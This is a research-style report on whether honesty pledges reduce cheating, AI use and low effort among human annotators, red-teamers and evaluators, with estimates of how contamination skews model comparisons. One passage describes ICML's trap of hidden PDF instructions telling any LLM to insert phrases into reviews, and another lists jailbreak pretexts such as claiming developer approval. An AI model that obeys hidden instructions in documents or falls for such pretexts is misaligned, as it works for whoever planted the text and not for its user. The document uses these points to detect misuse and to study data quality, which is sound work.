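| Request not to look up answers, with sympathy for people who forget facts | 22% | 4.5 |
| Request plus a limit of 30 seconds per question | 16% | 4.3 |
| Request plus the question "Will you answer … without help from outside sources?" | 10% | 4.4 |

The lower scores are better evidence than the admissions that the promise reduced searching for answers. If the promise had only made students less willing to admit to searching, their scores should have stayed the same. Instead, they got fewer questions right and spent less time on them, as one would expect if fewer of them were searching. The time limit may also have lowered scores by rushing honest students, which is one reason Clifford and Jerit prefer the promise.

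Their data also allow a rare comparison between stating a rule and asking people to promise to follow it. Both the sympathetic request and the commitment told students that it was important not to use outside sources, but only the commitment required a yes or no. Compared with the request, the commitment more than halved the share who admitted cheating, but average scores differed by only 0.1 of a question. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is nearly three times as large. Most of the reduction in actual searching could therefore have come from stating the rule clearly. The two messages also differed in other ways, so the test is imperfect, but it gives a reason not to judge a pledge by how many people admit to cheating.

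The results for other groups were weaker. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, the promise cut admitted cheating from 14 to 6 percent, while scores stayed at about five out of eight. Among 300 Mechanical Turk workers, it cut admissions from 6.6 to 1.5 percent, again without a significant change in scores. Clifford and Jerit conclude that there was little cheating to prevent on Mechanical Turk. The promise may also have mainly discouraged people from admitting that they had cheated.

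There was one sign that the promise improved the YouGov data, though it just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who had made the promise, quiz scores were somewhat better at predicting how much a person had to say about gun control and health care, as you would expect if the scores reflected real knowledge. The promise didn't annoy people, since those who made it were as willing as the others to take a similar survey again.

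The low rate of cheating on Mechanical Turk is not reassuring today. Workers who earn a fixed sum per task lose money when they spend time looking up a politician, but they can earn more by using a chatbot if it saves them time. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers who admitted using an LLM took 22 percent less time than the others. A promise that stopped a few curious people from searching may not stop workers who could earn more by breaking it.

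### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Experts break such promises too, even when their own work is at stake. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies on researchers to judge papers that others submit, which is similar to grading an AI model's answers. ICML set two policies for its 2026 conference. The strict policy banned reviewers from using LLMs, while the permissive one let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their writing, as long as they formed the judgments themselves.

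Reviewers said in advance which policy they would accept, and the organisers assigned the strict one only to people who had chosen it or said either was fine. Some may have agreed for practical reasons, because authors who wanted their own papers reviewed under the strict policy had to be willing to follow it when reviewing. Under the rules, violators could also have their own submissions rejected.

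The organisers then set a trap, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain:

1. They built a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF file telling any LLM to include those two phrases in its review. A person reading the paper would not see it.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases.
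4. A person checked every match, for instance to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text.

The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to use no LLMs. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own papers, and the conference rejected those 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000, because two random phrases from such a long list almost never appear together by accident.

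The number of violations was certainly higher than 795. The method mainly catches reviewers who give the whole file to a chatbot and paste its answer into the form. It misses those who rewrite the answer, remove the hidden text, or ask the chatbot for opinions and write the review themselves. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time, but not always. The method was also public for almost the entire review period, so anyone who had heard of it could avoid it.

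Agarwal and colleagues say the flagged reviews made up about 1 percent of all reviews. That total includes reviews under the permissive policy, so the detected rate among reviews by people who had agreed to the strict one must have been higher. If half of all reviews fell under the strict policy, for example, the rate would be about 2 percent.

Of the 506 reviewers caught using an LLM, only 51 were caught in more than half of their reviews. Many may have used one only when they were tired or short of time, as self-concept maintenance would predict. The trap may also have missed their other AI-written reviews.

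In this case, an explicit agreement, a choice of rules and a serious penalty together did not prevent all violations, and it is unknown how many they prevented. The published numbers don't reveal the agreement's effect, because no comparison group faced the same ban without agreeing to it. Suppose 5 percent of strict-policy reviewers broke the rule. The agreement halved the violations if 10 percent would have broken the rule without agreeing to it, but had no effect if 5 percent would have done so anyway.

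ICML's policy allowed the organisers to randomly assign some willing reviewers to either a ban on LLMs or limited permission to use them, as an experiment. Comparing the groups could show how the two rules affect reviews, but it would not isolate the effect of promising to comply, since both groups had agreed to follow a policy. To measure that effect, a conference would have to ban LLMs for everyone in the experiment and ask a random half to confirm that they will comply.

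### Common practice and the trial that could test it

Researchers who collect data have adopted warnings about LLM use without knowing whether they work. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed LLM use in their data. Nearly all of them had expected it, and 31 had taken precautions. The most common precaution was a warning about LLM use (21 researchers), followed by attention checks (19) and blocking copy and paste (10).

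The survey can't show that the warnings failed, because it asked only people who had noticed LLM use about their precautions. A researcher whose warning had worked perfectly would have noticed none and would be missing from the figures. Velutharambath and colleagues say the effect of warnings is hard to assess, and note that a warning could give participants the idea of using an LLM.

Nine of the 155 researchers who answered their own survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it, which the instructions didn't forbid. This illustrates how ordinary AI use has become.

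A large trial now under way could provide better evidence. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered a plan to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific and up to 1,000 more on other platforms for *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. Participants answer opinion questions, solve probability problems, write summaries and label data, so the trial covers real data work as well as surveys.

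The plan varies four things independently:

- base pay, which is high or low
- a bonus for performance, which is zero, low or high
- technical tools that discourage AI use, which are present or absent
- sanctions for AI use, which are either absent or consist of "moral persuasion and monetary penalty"

The researchers will estimate AI use from typing, pasting, mouse movements, the text itself and participants' own reports. They will also measure performance, which matters because a message that reduces AI use may make the work worse, as the direct request did in 2023.

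Half of the participants will face the sanction, so the trial can detect fairly small effects. If 8 percent of Prolific participants would otherwise use AI, a comparison of 1,500 people with 1,500 others has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 5.4 percent.

But the plan appears to combine the moral appeal with the fine. It lists 24 combinations of conditions (2 × 3 × 2 × 2), which is the total if the appeal and the fine are always used together or not at all. If AI use falls, the fine alone might explain it. The trial could therefore show that a company should use both, without showing whether the appeal adds anything.

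The registry entry, last updated in May 2026, contains no results, and the trial is due to end on 31 December 2026. Another registered project, *Honesty Interventions in Online Surveys*, is designed to test whether honesty oaths and nudges reduce dishonesty and shirking. To separate the effect of the moral appeal from that of the fine, a trial would need one group that gets only the appeal, one that gets only the fine, one that gets both and one that gets neither. All four groups would need to be given the rule about AI in the same words.

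## How much bad data comes from dishonesty

Moral prompts can only help when workers knowingly break the rules, so a company needs to know how much of its bad data comes from deliberate rule-breaking. Nobody has measured this share for a typical AI dataset, but studies of annotators give some idea of it. There is much less evidence on red-teaming and evaluation.

### Honest annotators disagree

Developers often treat disagreement between annotators as a sign of bad work. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of AI replies. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better on 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

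The researchers read samples of these disagreements to look for causes. The length of the replies played a part in about four in ten. Unclear requests accounted for about a fifth. For example, one request told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one reply the chatbot said it was a server, while in the other it began to act like one, and the user could have wanted either. Taste or an unclear request influenced more than three-quarters of the disagreements.

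That figure probably overstates honest disagreement, because the list of causes did not include carelessness. If an annotator picks at random between a long reply and a short one, any resulting disagreement looks like a difference in taste about length.

People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Annotators in that dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart to 20 percent of the near-identical pairs they rated.

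In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 29 percent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of it. The paper's headline figure of 36 percent also counts pairs in which one request was more harmful than the other.

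Ghafouri and colleagues studied 44 cases in which an annotator gave contradictory judgments of the same exchange. They concluded that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 cases and made up an opinion on the spot in 14. They also report that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks. But a careless answer about an exchange like "Hello" looks the same as a missing opinion, so some of the 25 may have been low effort. A pledge can't give people an opinion, although it might encourage them to choose "no preference" if the form offers it.

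Factual labels have similar problems. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) modelled labelling errors statistically and found that ambiguous meaning was the main feature of an item that led annotators away from the consensus. Yet annotators were less likely to think their own labels were wrong on ambiguous items. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 200,000 image-labelling tasks from a professional platform. The main predictors of disagreement with the majority were an ambiguous image, differences between workers, and fatigue during a shift.

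### Tired, hurried and badly briefed workers

Fatigue is harder to classify because it can make a careful worker careless without any decision to cheat. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, mostly because of two annotators, and agreement fell fastest in the same batches. Three people are too few to show how common this is, and runs also get longer if later batches contain more items of one kind.

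Employers create some of the pressure through working conditions as well as flat rates. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Alphabet workers (AWU-CWA) and an advocacy group (TechEquity), surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025. Their median wage was $15 an hour. About 69 percent had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those workers thought the targets were often too short for accurate work. Only 14 percent said their employer's standards were completely clear, and only 13 percent said they had been trained for every task they got. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be over-represented.

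One worker in the survey had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours, and earned nothing for extra time. A pledge to watch every video in full would force this person to work unpaid or to lie. A company should therefore check that workers can do the job honestly in the time it pays for before asking them for a pledge.

Companies also sway honest workers by showing them AI suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotations from community discussions by theme. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels changed. They spent no less time on each quotation than people without suggestions and failed basic comprehension checks about as often, so they don't seem to have been careless.

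In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. People let more wrong figures through when correcting them took extra work. A pledge might reduce this corner-cutting. But attitudes to AI predicted performance best. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who miss errors because they trust the AI aren't being dishonest. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

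### Spam and traded accounts

The best counts of bad workers come from datasets whose creators kept the answers they rejected. For *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that suited their analysis. In one, a set of AI safety ratings, quality checks had identified 19 of 123 annotators (15 percent) as spammers. In the other, a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, the figure was 40 of 207 (19 percent).

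These rates may not be typical, and they aren't rates of dishonesty. The checks combined several signs of poor quality, so they probably caught some honest people who had lost concentration. Most of the spammers' answers looked statistically like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random. Common filtering methods flag unusual answers, so they often removed honest people with minority views.

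A few prolific workers can do a lot of damage to a dataset. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts by their position on Brexit. Agreement in the first two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, and the researchers found several of the busiest workers labelling posts without reading them. After others relabelled those posts, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. Some of that rise may come from the method, since replacing workers whose labels look random also removes some honest disagreement. All the workers had approval ratings of at least 98 percent, partly because many requesters avoid rejecting bad work for fear of poor reviews.

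Reports from inside labelling companies describe worse problems but give no reliable rates. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation into work that Scale AI did for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager said that nobody verified degrees and that the company once moved 800 spammers into the manager's team. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before customers received the data.

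TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI also labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating" in publicly accessible spreadsheets. The "cheating" label shows that the company suspected a contractor, but doesn't prove that the contractor cheated.

Other workers lie about who they are. *AI training is booming*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, counts at least 100 Facebook groups that offered accounts on AI-training platforms. About 40 of those groups have since been removed. One broker told AlgorithmWatch that he obtained ten fake Outlier accounts a day, and a worker in Kenya said he split his earnings equally with the Canadian whose account he used. Outlier says it verifies identities and deactivates suspicious accounts.

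These sellers are unreliable sources, and one took $100 from the reporters without delivering an account. We also can't infer much about the quality of the labels from the trade. Someone who rents an account has a reason to work well, since poor work can get it suspended. The labels could be accurate even though the record of who made them is false. A pledge is unlikely to help here, because the person doing the work may never see it.

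The most recent reports concern AI use. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors who rate and improve ChatGPT's replies. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, says its contracts forbid LLM use and that it removes anyone it catches. Anyone Mercor removed for this had therefore accepted the rule in writing.

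The dismissals are an uncertain measure of how many people cheat because reviewers relied partly on writing style and speed, which are unreliable signs of AI use. But one contractor admitted using AI for "a little boost" and described the job as joyless. Another, who had worked for various AI companies, said they chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the model, though they had felt guilty at first. A pledge might have deterred the first contractor, but probably not the second, who had come to see sabotage as justified.

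### A rough estimate for annotation

The share of errors that comes from guessing depends on how often careful workers are wrong. Suppose workers answer yes/no questions and guessers are wrong half the time.

| Workers who guess | Careful workers' error rate | Wrong labels overall | Share of wrong labels from guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 12.0% | 21% |
| 5% | 20% | 21.5% | 12% |
| 15% | 10% | 16.0% | 47% |
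| 15% | 20% | 24.5% | 31% |

The 15 percent rows use the lower of the two spam rates that Fleisig and colleagues reported. For factual questions on an open crowd-work platform, a reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a half of wrong labels come from people who aren't trying. The dishonest share is smaller, because some of those people are tired or confused rather than dishonest. Even if every guesser in the third row became careful, 10 percent of the labels would still be wrong.

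The share due to dishonesty is probably lower among trained, supervised annotators and higher in a project that hires quickly and doesn't check its workers. It is almost impossible to estimate for preference data, but most disagreement there probably has honest causes. A company whose annotators disagree on a third of pairs therefore shouldn't conclude that a third of the work is bad.

These estimates leave out LLM use, which may not show up as wrong labels.

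### What red-teamers earn by exaggerating

Payment can distort red-teaming even if nobody lies. Suppose a developer pays $5 for each successful attack. A red-teamer knows a trick that works half the time, and each new variation takes five minutes to write. Writing variations earns $30 an hour. Inventing a new kind of attack takes half an hour and works one time in five, which earns $2 an hour. A sensible worker will submit dozens of working versions of the same trick, and the developer will learn about only one weakness.

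If severe failures pay more, workers also have a reason to exaggerate. A chatbot that gives vague advice about picking locks has arguably helped a burglar, and the person who rates this as "minor" or "serious" may be the one who gets the bonus. Workers also have a reason to choose easy targets. Making a model repeat an insult takes little skill, but a crude scoring rule may count it as a success.

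The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity includes an example of this pressure. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make an AI system "break" and earned nothing if it didn't. Two hours of work at the survey's median wage is worth $30, while participants in the oath megastudy could gain only a few pence by lying. A worker who is almost out of time has a strong reason to present a harmless reply as a dangerous one. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how often workers misreport results.

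Contributions are also very uneven. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowd workers. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so if some of them cut corners, they would damage a disproportionate share of the dataset. Reviewers often disagreed about how successful an attack had been, so an inflated severity rating can be hard to tell from an honest one.

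Public competitions have since collected far more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Reused attacks can therefore help show how many models share a weakness, as long as the developer doesn't count each copy as a new discovery.

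An honesty pledge is an awkward fit for this work, since the task itself requires deception. A red-teamer may pretend to be a nurse, invent a dying relative or claim that the developer has approved a request. Someone who has promised to "be honest throughout this task" could reasonably wonder whether any of that is allowed. The pledge should separate what people tell the AI system from what they tell the developer. It could cover three matters:

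- Reporting: "My log shows every attempt, including the failures, and I have not edited the model's replies."
- Originality: "I have marked every attack that I copied or adapted from someone else, from my own earlier work or from an AI tool."
- Severity: "I have rated each reply by the written scale, and I would give the same rating if it did not affect my pay."

The promise about severity is probably the most useful of these, because a severity rating depends on judgment, while a developer can often check the log and software can find near-copies within a dataset. The promise about originality would help mainly with material copied from outside the dataset. Neither promise will get people to come up with new kinds of attack if the developer keeps paying them $30 an hour for old ones.

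None of the pledge experiments described so far recruited red-teamers, so the effect of a pledge on their work is unknown. Pretending for hours might make people more relaxed about the truth in their reports, or they might have no trouble keeping the pretending separate from the reporting. A developer could test the pledge by asking a random half of its red-teamers to make the severity promise, then having reviewers who don't know who promised rate the same replies.

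### Votes on public leaderboards

Some public websites rank chatbots by asking visitors to compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. The voters are mostly unpaid and anonymous, and nobody can check whether they read both replies. Careless votes and partisan votes damage the rankings in different ways.

Careless votes make models look more alike. If 60 percent of 2,000 careful voters prefer model A, adding 500 random votes reduces model A's share to 58 percent. Partisan votes push the result in one direction. If 2,000 honest votes split equally, 100 extra votes from fans of model A raise its share to 52.4 percent, which could change the order of two closely matched models. Hiding the models' names doesn't always prevent this, because a fan can sometimes identify a model from its style.

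Honest votes can also be misleading, because many people prefer a confident, well-formatted answer and don't notice that it is wrong. A short promise to read both replies might reduce carelessness, but a fan or a company that wants to win has little reason to keep it, and it would have no effect on automated voters.

### Wrong answers in expert tests

Errors in test questions show that data can be very bad even when nobody cheats. Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025, is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by academics and other specialists. Its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed to answer.

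In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong*. The audit used an AI research tool and human experts, and found that published research directly contradicted 29 percent of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse blamed the review process, which didn't require reviewers to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes.

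The exam's makers responded with their own expert review and estimated that about 18 percent of answers in biology, chemistry and health were disputed, and about 15 percent across the public questions. They also announced a version that they would keep correcting. The two reviews' estimates differ partly because experts disagree about what counts as wrong. Even the lower estimate is high enough to matter when developers compare models whose scores are a few points apart.

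Keeping only the questions that AI models fail also raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong official answer. If the models solve 80 percent of the other 950, 190 of those remain. The models almost never give the same wrong answer as the official key, so nearly all 50 faulty questions remain too. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent without any dishonesty.

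A prize could tempt someone to submit a question they know is flawed, but neither FutureHouse's audit nor the makers' reply shows that this happened. A general honesty pledge would not stop an expert from submitting a wrong answer they sincerely believe. Asking the expert to confirm that they have checked the answer against a named source might help, mainly because reviewers could then check that source themselves.

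### Human baselines and graders

Human baselines can be too high or too low. Suppose people average 60 percent on a test without help and 90 percent with a chatbot. If one in five secretly uses a chatbot, the overall average rises to 66 percent and the AI model being tested looks worse. If one in five instead barely tries and scores 30 percent, the average falls to 54 percent and the model looks better. Paying for high scores encourages effort, but it also makes cheating more profitable.

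A pledge is well suited to the cheating half of this problem because the rule is simple and people know when they break it. The closest evidence comes from the political knowledge quizzes, but nobody in those experiments had a chatbot. A pledge can't fix a baseline built from the wrong people, such as one that compares a medical model with volunteers who have never studied medicine.

An evaluation can become circular if graders ask a chatbot which of two replies is better, because the developer is then measuring how one model rates another's replies. The contractors Cox interviewed were rating replies for training, but people who grade tests could take the same shortcut. The contractors' employer banned AI, including translation tools and the writing assistant Grammarly, even for the people who reviewed the graders.

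The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows that this can happen even when everyone knows about it. Language models scored significantly better when the correct answers came from people who had seen a language model's suggestions than when they came from people who hadn't. The scores rose because the suggestions had shifted people's labels towards the models' answers, and a promise to be honest would not have prevented that.

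### Where a pledge could help

| Type of failure | Annotation | Red-teaming | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error or unclear instructions | Could not help, unless it makes people more careful | Could not help | Could not help with test answers that experts sincerely believe |
| Honest disagreement, or no real opinion | Could not help | Could not help with honest disputes about severity | Could not help |
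| Low effort | Could help a little; trials give mixed results | Evidence missing; pay may reward repetition | Evidence missing for leaderboard voters and baselines |
| Undisclosed LLM use | Could help; direct requests reduced estimated use modestly | Evidence missing; rules on AI tools must be clear | Could help with baselines and graders; no trial has measured by how much |
| Fabrication | Could help with ordinary workers, but not with traded accounts | Could help in principle; evidence missing | Evidence missing |
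| Deliberate manipulation | Unlikely to help with sabotage | Could help with inflated severity; evidence missing | Unlikely to help with partisan or automated votes |

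## How large and lasting an effect a data project would need

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 answers that people are meant to write themselves. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 27.6 percent of workers used an LLM when they got no request about AI. At that rate, 2,760 of the answers would be written with an LLM. Their most effective combination, a direct request plus an image of the text, would still leave 1,590 such answers.

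Nobody has measured how much an honesty pledge alone reduces LLM use on this kind of task. The table therefore uses results from other experiments, on the assumption that the same proportional reduction would apply here.

| Measure | Where the reduction comes from | Contaminated answers in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,760 |
| General oath | Coin-flip experiment, share who skipped the task | 2,590 |
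| Average oath | Transfer from a tax game | 2,190 |
| Direct request | 2023 LLM experiment, average over page designs | 2,100 |
| Best oath | Transfer from a tax game | 1,630 |
| Direct request and image | 2023 LLM experiment | 1,590 |

The tax-game rows use the shares of people who under-reported their income in the oath megastudy by Zickfeld and colleagues. These were 31.3 percent without an oath, 18.5 percent under the best oath and about 24.8 percent across all the oaths. After correcting for the winner's curse, the best oath would leave roughly 1,780 contaminated answers instead of 1,630.

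Even these figures are probably optimistic, because a worker who keeps a promise not to use a chatbot gives up several minutes on every answer, whereas people in the experiments gave up a few pence once. The second row may be more accurate for tedious work, because Jacquemet and colleagues measured whether people did the task at all, and the small improvement they found could easily be due to chance.

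### What contamination does to a comparison between models

Suppose a developer asks people to choose between replies from model A and model B. If workers pass some of the comparisons to a chatbot, the result is a mixture:

observed win rate = (1 − ε)p + εq,

where ε is the contaminated share, p is how often people really prefer A, and q is how often A wins in the contaminated answers. Say people prefer A 55 percent of the time and the chatbot picks it 40 percent of the time. With 28 percent contamination, A's observed win rate is 0.72 × 0.55 + 0.28 × 0.40 = 0.508, so a clear lead looks like a tie.

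The table adds two closer contests, with q still at 0.40.

| True preference for A | 28% contaminated | 16% contaminated | 2% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.508 | 0.526 | 0.547 |
| 0.52 | 0.486 | 0.501 | 0.518 |
| 0.51 | 0.479 | 0.492 | 0.508 |

In the first row, nearly halving the contamination is well worthwhile. The developer would need about 15,000 comparisons to distinguish 0.508 from a tie with 95 percent confidence, but only about 1,400 to distinguish 0.526. The measured lead is still only about half the true one, and collecting more data of the same quality won't correct that underestimate. In the last row, the developer picks the wrong model even after the improvement, and a larger sample would only increase their confidence in that choice.

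The wrong model wins once contamination, ε, exceeds (p − 0.5)/(p − q). That threshold is 33 percent in the first row, 17 percent in the second and 9 percent in the third. A pledge that cuts contamination from 28 to 16 percent therefore changes the winner only in contests whose threshold lies between 16 and 28 percent. Contamination doesn't affect the win rate if the chatbot picks A as often as people do (q = p), and it exaggerates A's lead if the chatbot picks A more often.

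A developer who knew ε and q could reverse the formula to recover the true preference. But workers' confessions are a poor way to estimate ε. If only about a third of LLM users confessed, as in the 2023 experiment, the developer would estimate contamination at about 10 percent instead of 28 percent and adjust 0.508 only to 0.52, not to the true 0.55.

Introducing a pledge partway through a project can also make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose a developer tests the old model without a pledge and the new one with it, each against the same rival. If people like both models equally and the pledge cuts contamination from 28 to 16 percent, the old model's measured win rate would be 0.508 and the new model's would be 0.526.

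### Why a good average doesn't stop a few determined people

Each contaminated answer lowers A's win rate in proportion to the gap between p and q. That gap is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 for a worker who copies the chatbot and 0.55 for someone who always votes for B. Cutting chatbot use from 28 to 16 percent raises A's win rate by 1.8 percentage points, but about 330 votes among the 10,000 from people who always choose B would cancel that gain.

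Pledge experiments also measure the drop in the number of rule-breakers, which can be larger than the drop in contaminated items. Suppose 95 workers submit 80 items each and five submit 480 each, for a total of 10,000. Twenty of the ordinary workers and all five of the busiest use a chatbot for every item, so 4,000 items are contaminated. If a pledge stops ten of the ordinary workers from doing this, the number of rule-breakers falls by 40 percent, about as much as under the best oath in the tax game, but the number of contaminated items falls by only 20 percent, to 3,200.

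The megastudy showed that moral prompts do affect some people who cheat a lot. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Le Maux and Necker found that their prompts produced the sharpest fall among people who claimed the maximum winnings. But these people wanted a little extra money, and none had a stake in the result of the study. Someone who wants a particular model to win has a reason to lie that a pledge doesn't address, so a developer has to guard against them by other means, such as limiting how many items one person can submit.

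### Whether the effect survives repetition

A labeller who starts five batches a day and sees a pledge before each one will see it about 100 times a month. No pledge experiment has shown people a pledge nearly that often. Peer and colleagues suggest that people may stop responding to pledges they see too often, but in their own experiment each person saw a pledge at most twice.

In that experiment, the effect of tick-box pledges shrank by about a quarter between the first set of 15 grids and the second. Over the last few grids, people who had ticked the box claimed almost as many as people who had made no pledge. If the effect kept shrinking by a quarter with every 15 items, only about 6 percent of it would remain after 150 items. This extrapolates from one small drop that may be partly chance, but a worker can label 150 items in little more than an hour.

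The effect of the copied pledge did not fade between the sets. The published version, *How pledges reduce dishonesty* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), concludes that repeating a pledge that people only read makes up for its fading effect. Anyone using the figures should also consult the journal's later correction, *Corrigendum to "How pledges reduce dishonesty"* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2024).

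Le Maux and Necker found that the effect did not fade over ten rounds. They had 1,744 Mechanical Turk workers guess which of six letters a virtual wheel would land on, then report whether they had guessed right, for 20 cents a time. By chance, workers would average 0.83 correct guesses in five rounds. One group saw only the ordinary instructions, a second also saw a moral reminder, and a third saw the reminder plus a statement that the researchers would compare reports with the results expected by chance.

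| Text shown before round 1 | Correct guesses reported, rounds 1–5 | Correct guesses reported, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 2.43 | 2.59 |
| Moral reminder | 2.11 | 2.19 |
| Moral reminder and stated check | 1.77 | 1.75 |

Some reported wins were genuine, so cheating fell by a larger proportion than total reported wins did. In the first five rounds, the reminder reduced false wins by about a fifth, and the reminder with the check reduced them by about two-fifths. The check carried no penalty and could not prove that any individual had lied. Everyone, including the group with ordinary instructions, had also read that by continuing they declared they would report honestly, so these reductions came on top of any effect of that declaration, which was easy to skim past.

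Groups that saw the texts only before round 6 responded slightly more strongly than groups that saw them at the start, but the difference could be due to chance. Telling people whether their own earlier reports looked honest had no clear additional effect. Because the effects of early prompts lasted and late prompts worked no better, Le Maux and Necker recommend prompting people as early as possible. However, their study took about ten minutes, so it shows only that the effects last for minutes. People who spent more hours a week earning money online also claimed more wins, which is a discouraging sign for full-time data work.

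Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, report six experiments in which repeated cheating could turn into continuous cheating. If that also happens to labellers, preventing the first shortcut matters more than a prompt's average effect suggests, which is another reason to prompt early. Given the problems with data in Ariely's earlier papers, the finding needs independent replication before a company relies on it.

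There is little evidence on whether the effect lasts for days. Kaplan reports in *Do Honesty Pledges Work?* that the effect of Peer and Feldman's pledge did not diminish over about two weeks, and that a reminder midway had no additional effect. Kaplan is a lawyer summarising their paper, so the two-week figure needs checking against the original.

In the clearest test over weeks with substantial money at stake, neither honour pledges nor reminders of them had a detectable effect on loan repayment. Bhanot (2017), in *Cheap Promises*, studied 4,883 first-time customers of an online lender, who borrowed $100 to $250 for 7 to 30 days. Some signed a pledge to repay, some retyped it before signing, and some wrote their own. Three days before the loan was due, half of those who had pledged got an email reminding them of their promise.

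Bhanot concludes that the borrowers who defaulted couldn't afford to repay. The lender also collected payments automatically, which left less for a promise to change. The experiment could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. A labeller with five minutes for a twenty-minute job is in a similar position to those borrowers, because a promise can't supply the missing time.

A moral message sent to existing debtors did better. Bursztyn, Fiorin and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Incentives in Credit Card Debt Repayment*, texted customers of an Islamic bank in Indonesia that not repaying a debt when one is able to repay it is an injustice. Late payment fell by 4.4 percentage points from 66 percent. That is useful to a bank, but it is a proportional reduction of only 7 percent. A similar reduction in a data project would leave about 2,580 contaminated answers in 10,000.

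A promise can still reduce lying when the stakes are higher. In the experiments in Norway and the United States that offered a $100 prize, people who had promised to be truthful lied less. The wording of the task may matter as much as the money. *Truth Telling Under Oath* describes an experiment with four levels of payment, in which an oath halved falsehoods when the instructions included the reminder that "a lie is a lie" and had a weaker effect when they didn't. But these participants were tempted only briefly, whereas a data worker's gain from cutting corners builds up over months.

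### What a pledge costs compared with a check

A small effect can be valuable when each form involves a lot of money. Peer and colleagues report that a promise of accuracy on a form for US government vendors raised the median declared sales by $445 and brought in $1.59 million in extra fees in one quarter. A single data label is worth far less, so even the few seconds a pledge adds to the task matter.

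The next table shows the cost of several measures for a batch of 120 labels that takes an hour. It uses the £10 an hour that Veselovsky and colleagues paid. The times and the expert's rate of £40 an hour are assumptions.

| Measure | Extra time per batch | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tick a pledge | 10 seconds | 3p |
| Retype a 52-word pledge | 78 seconds | 22p |
| Answer ten gold questions | 5 minutes | 83p |
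| Expert rechecks six labels | 3 minutes | £2 |
| Second worker labels everything | 1 hour | £10 |

The pledge is by far the cheapest of these measures, but it doesn't correct honest mistakes, as a second label does, or let the company measure how bad the data is, as an audit does.

Suppose a written answer takes ten minutes and is worthless if contaminated. A ten-second pledge before every answer adds 1.7 percent to the cost, so to pay for itself it has to prevent at least 170 contaminated answers in 10,000. The average oath would prevent 570 if its effect in the tax game carried over to written answers. Retyping the long pledge before every answer adds 13 percent and would have to prevent 1,300, but even the best oath would prevent only 1,130 on the same assumption. Retyping it once an hour adds about 2 percent and could easily be worthwhile.

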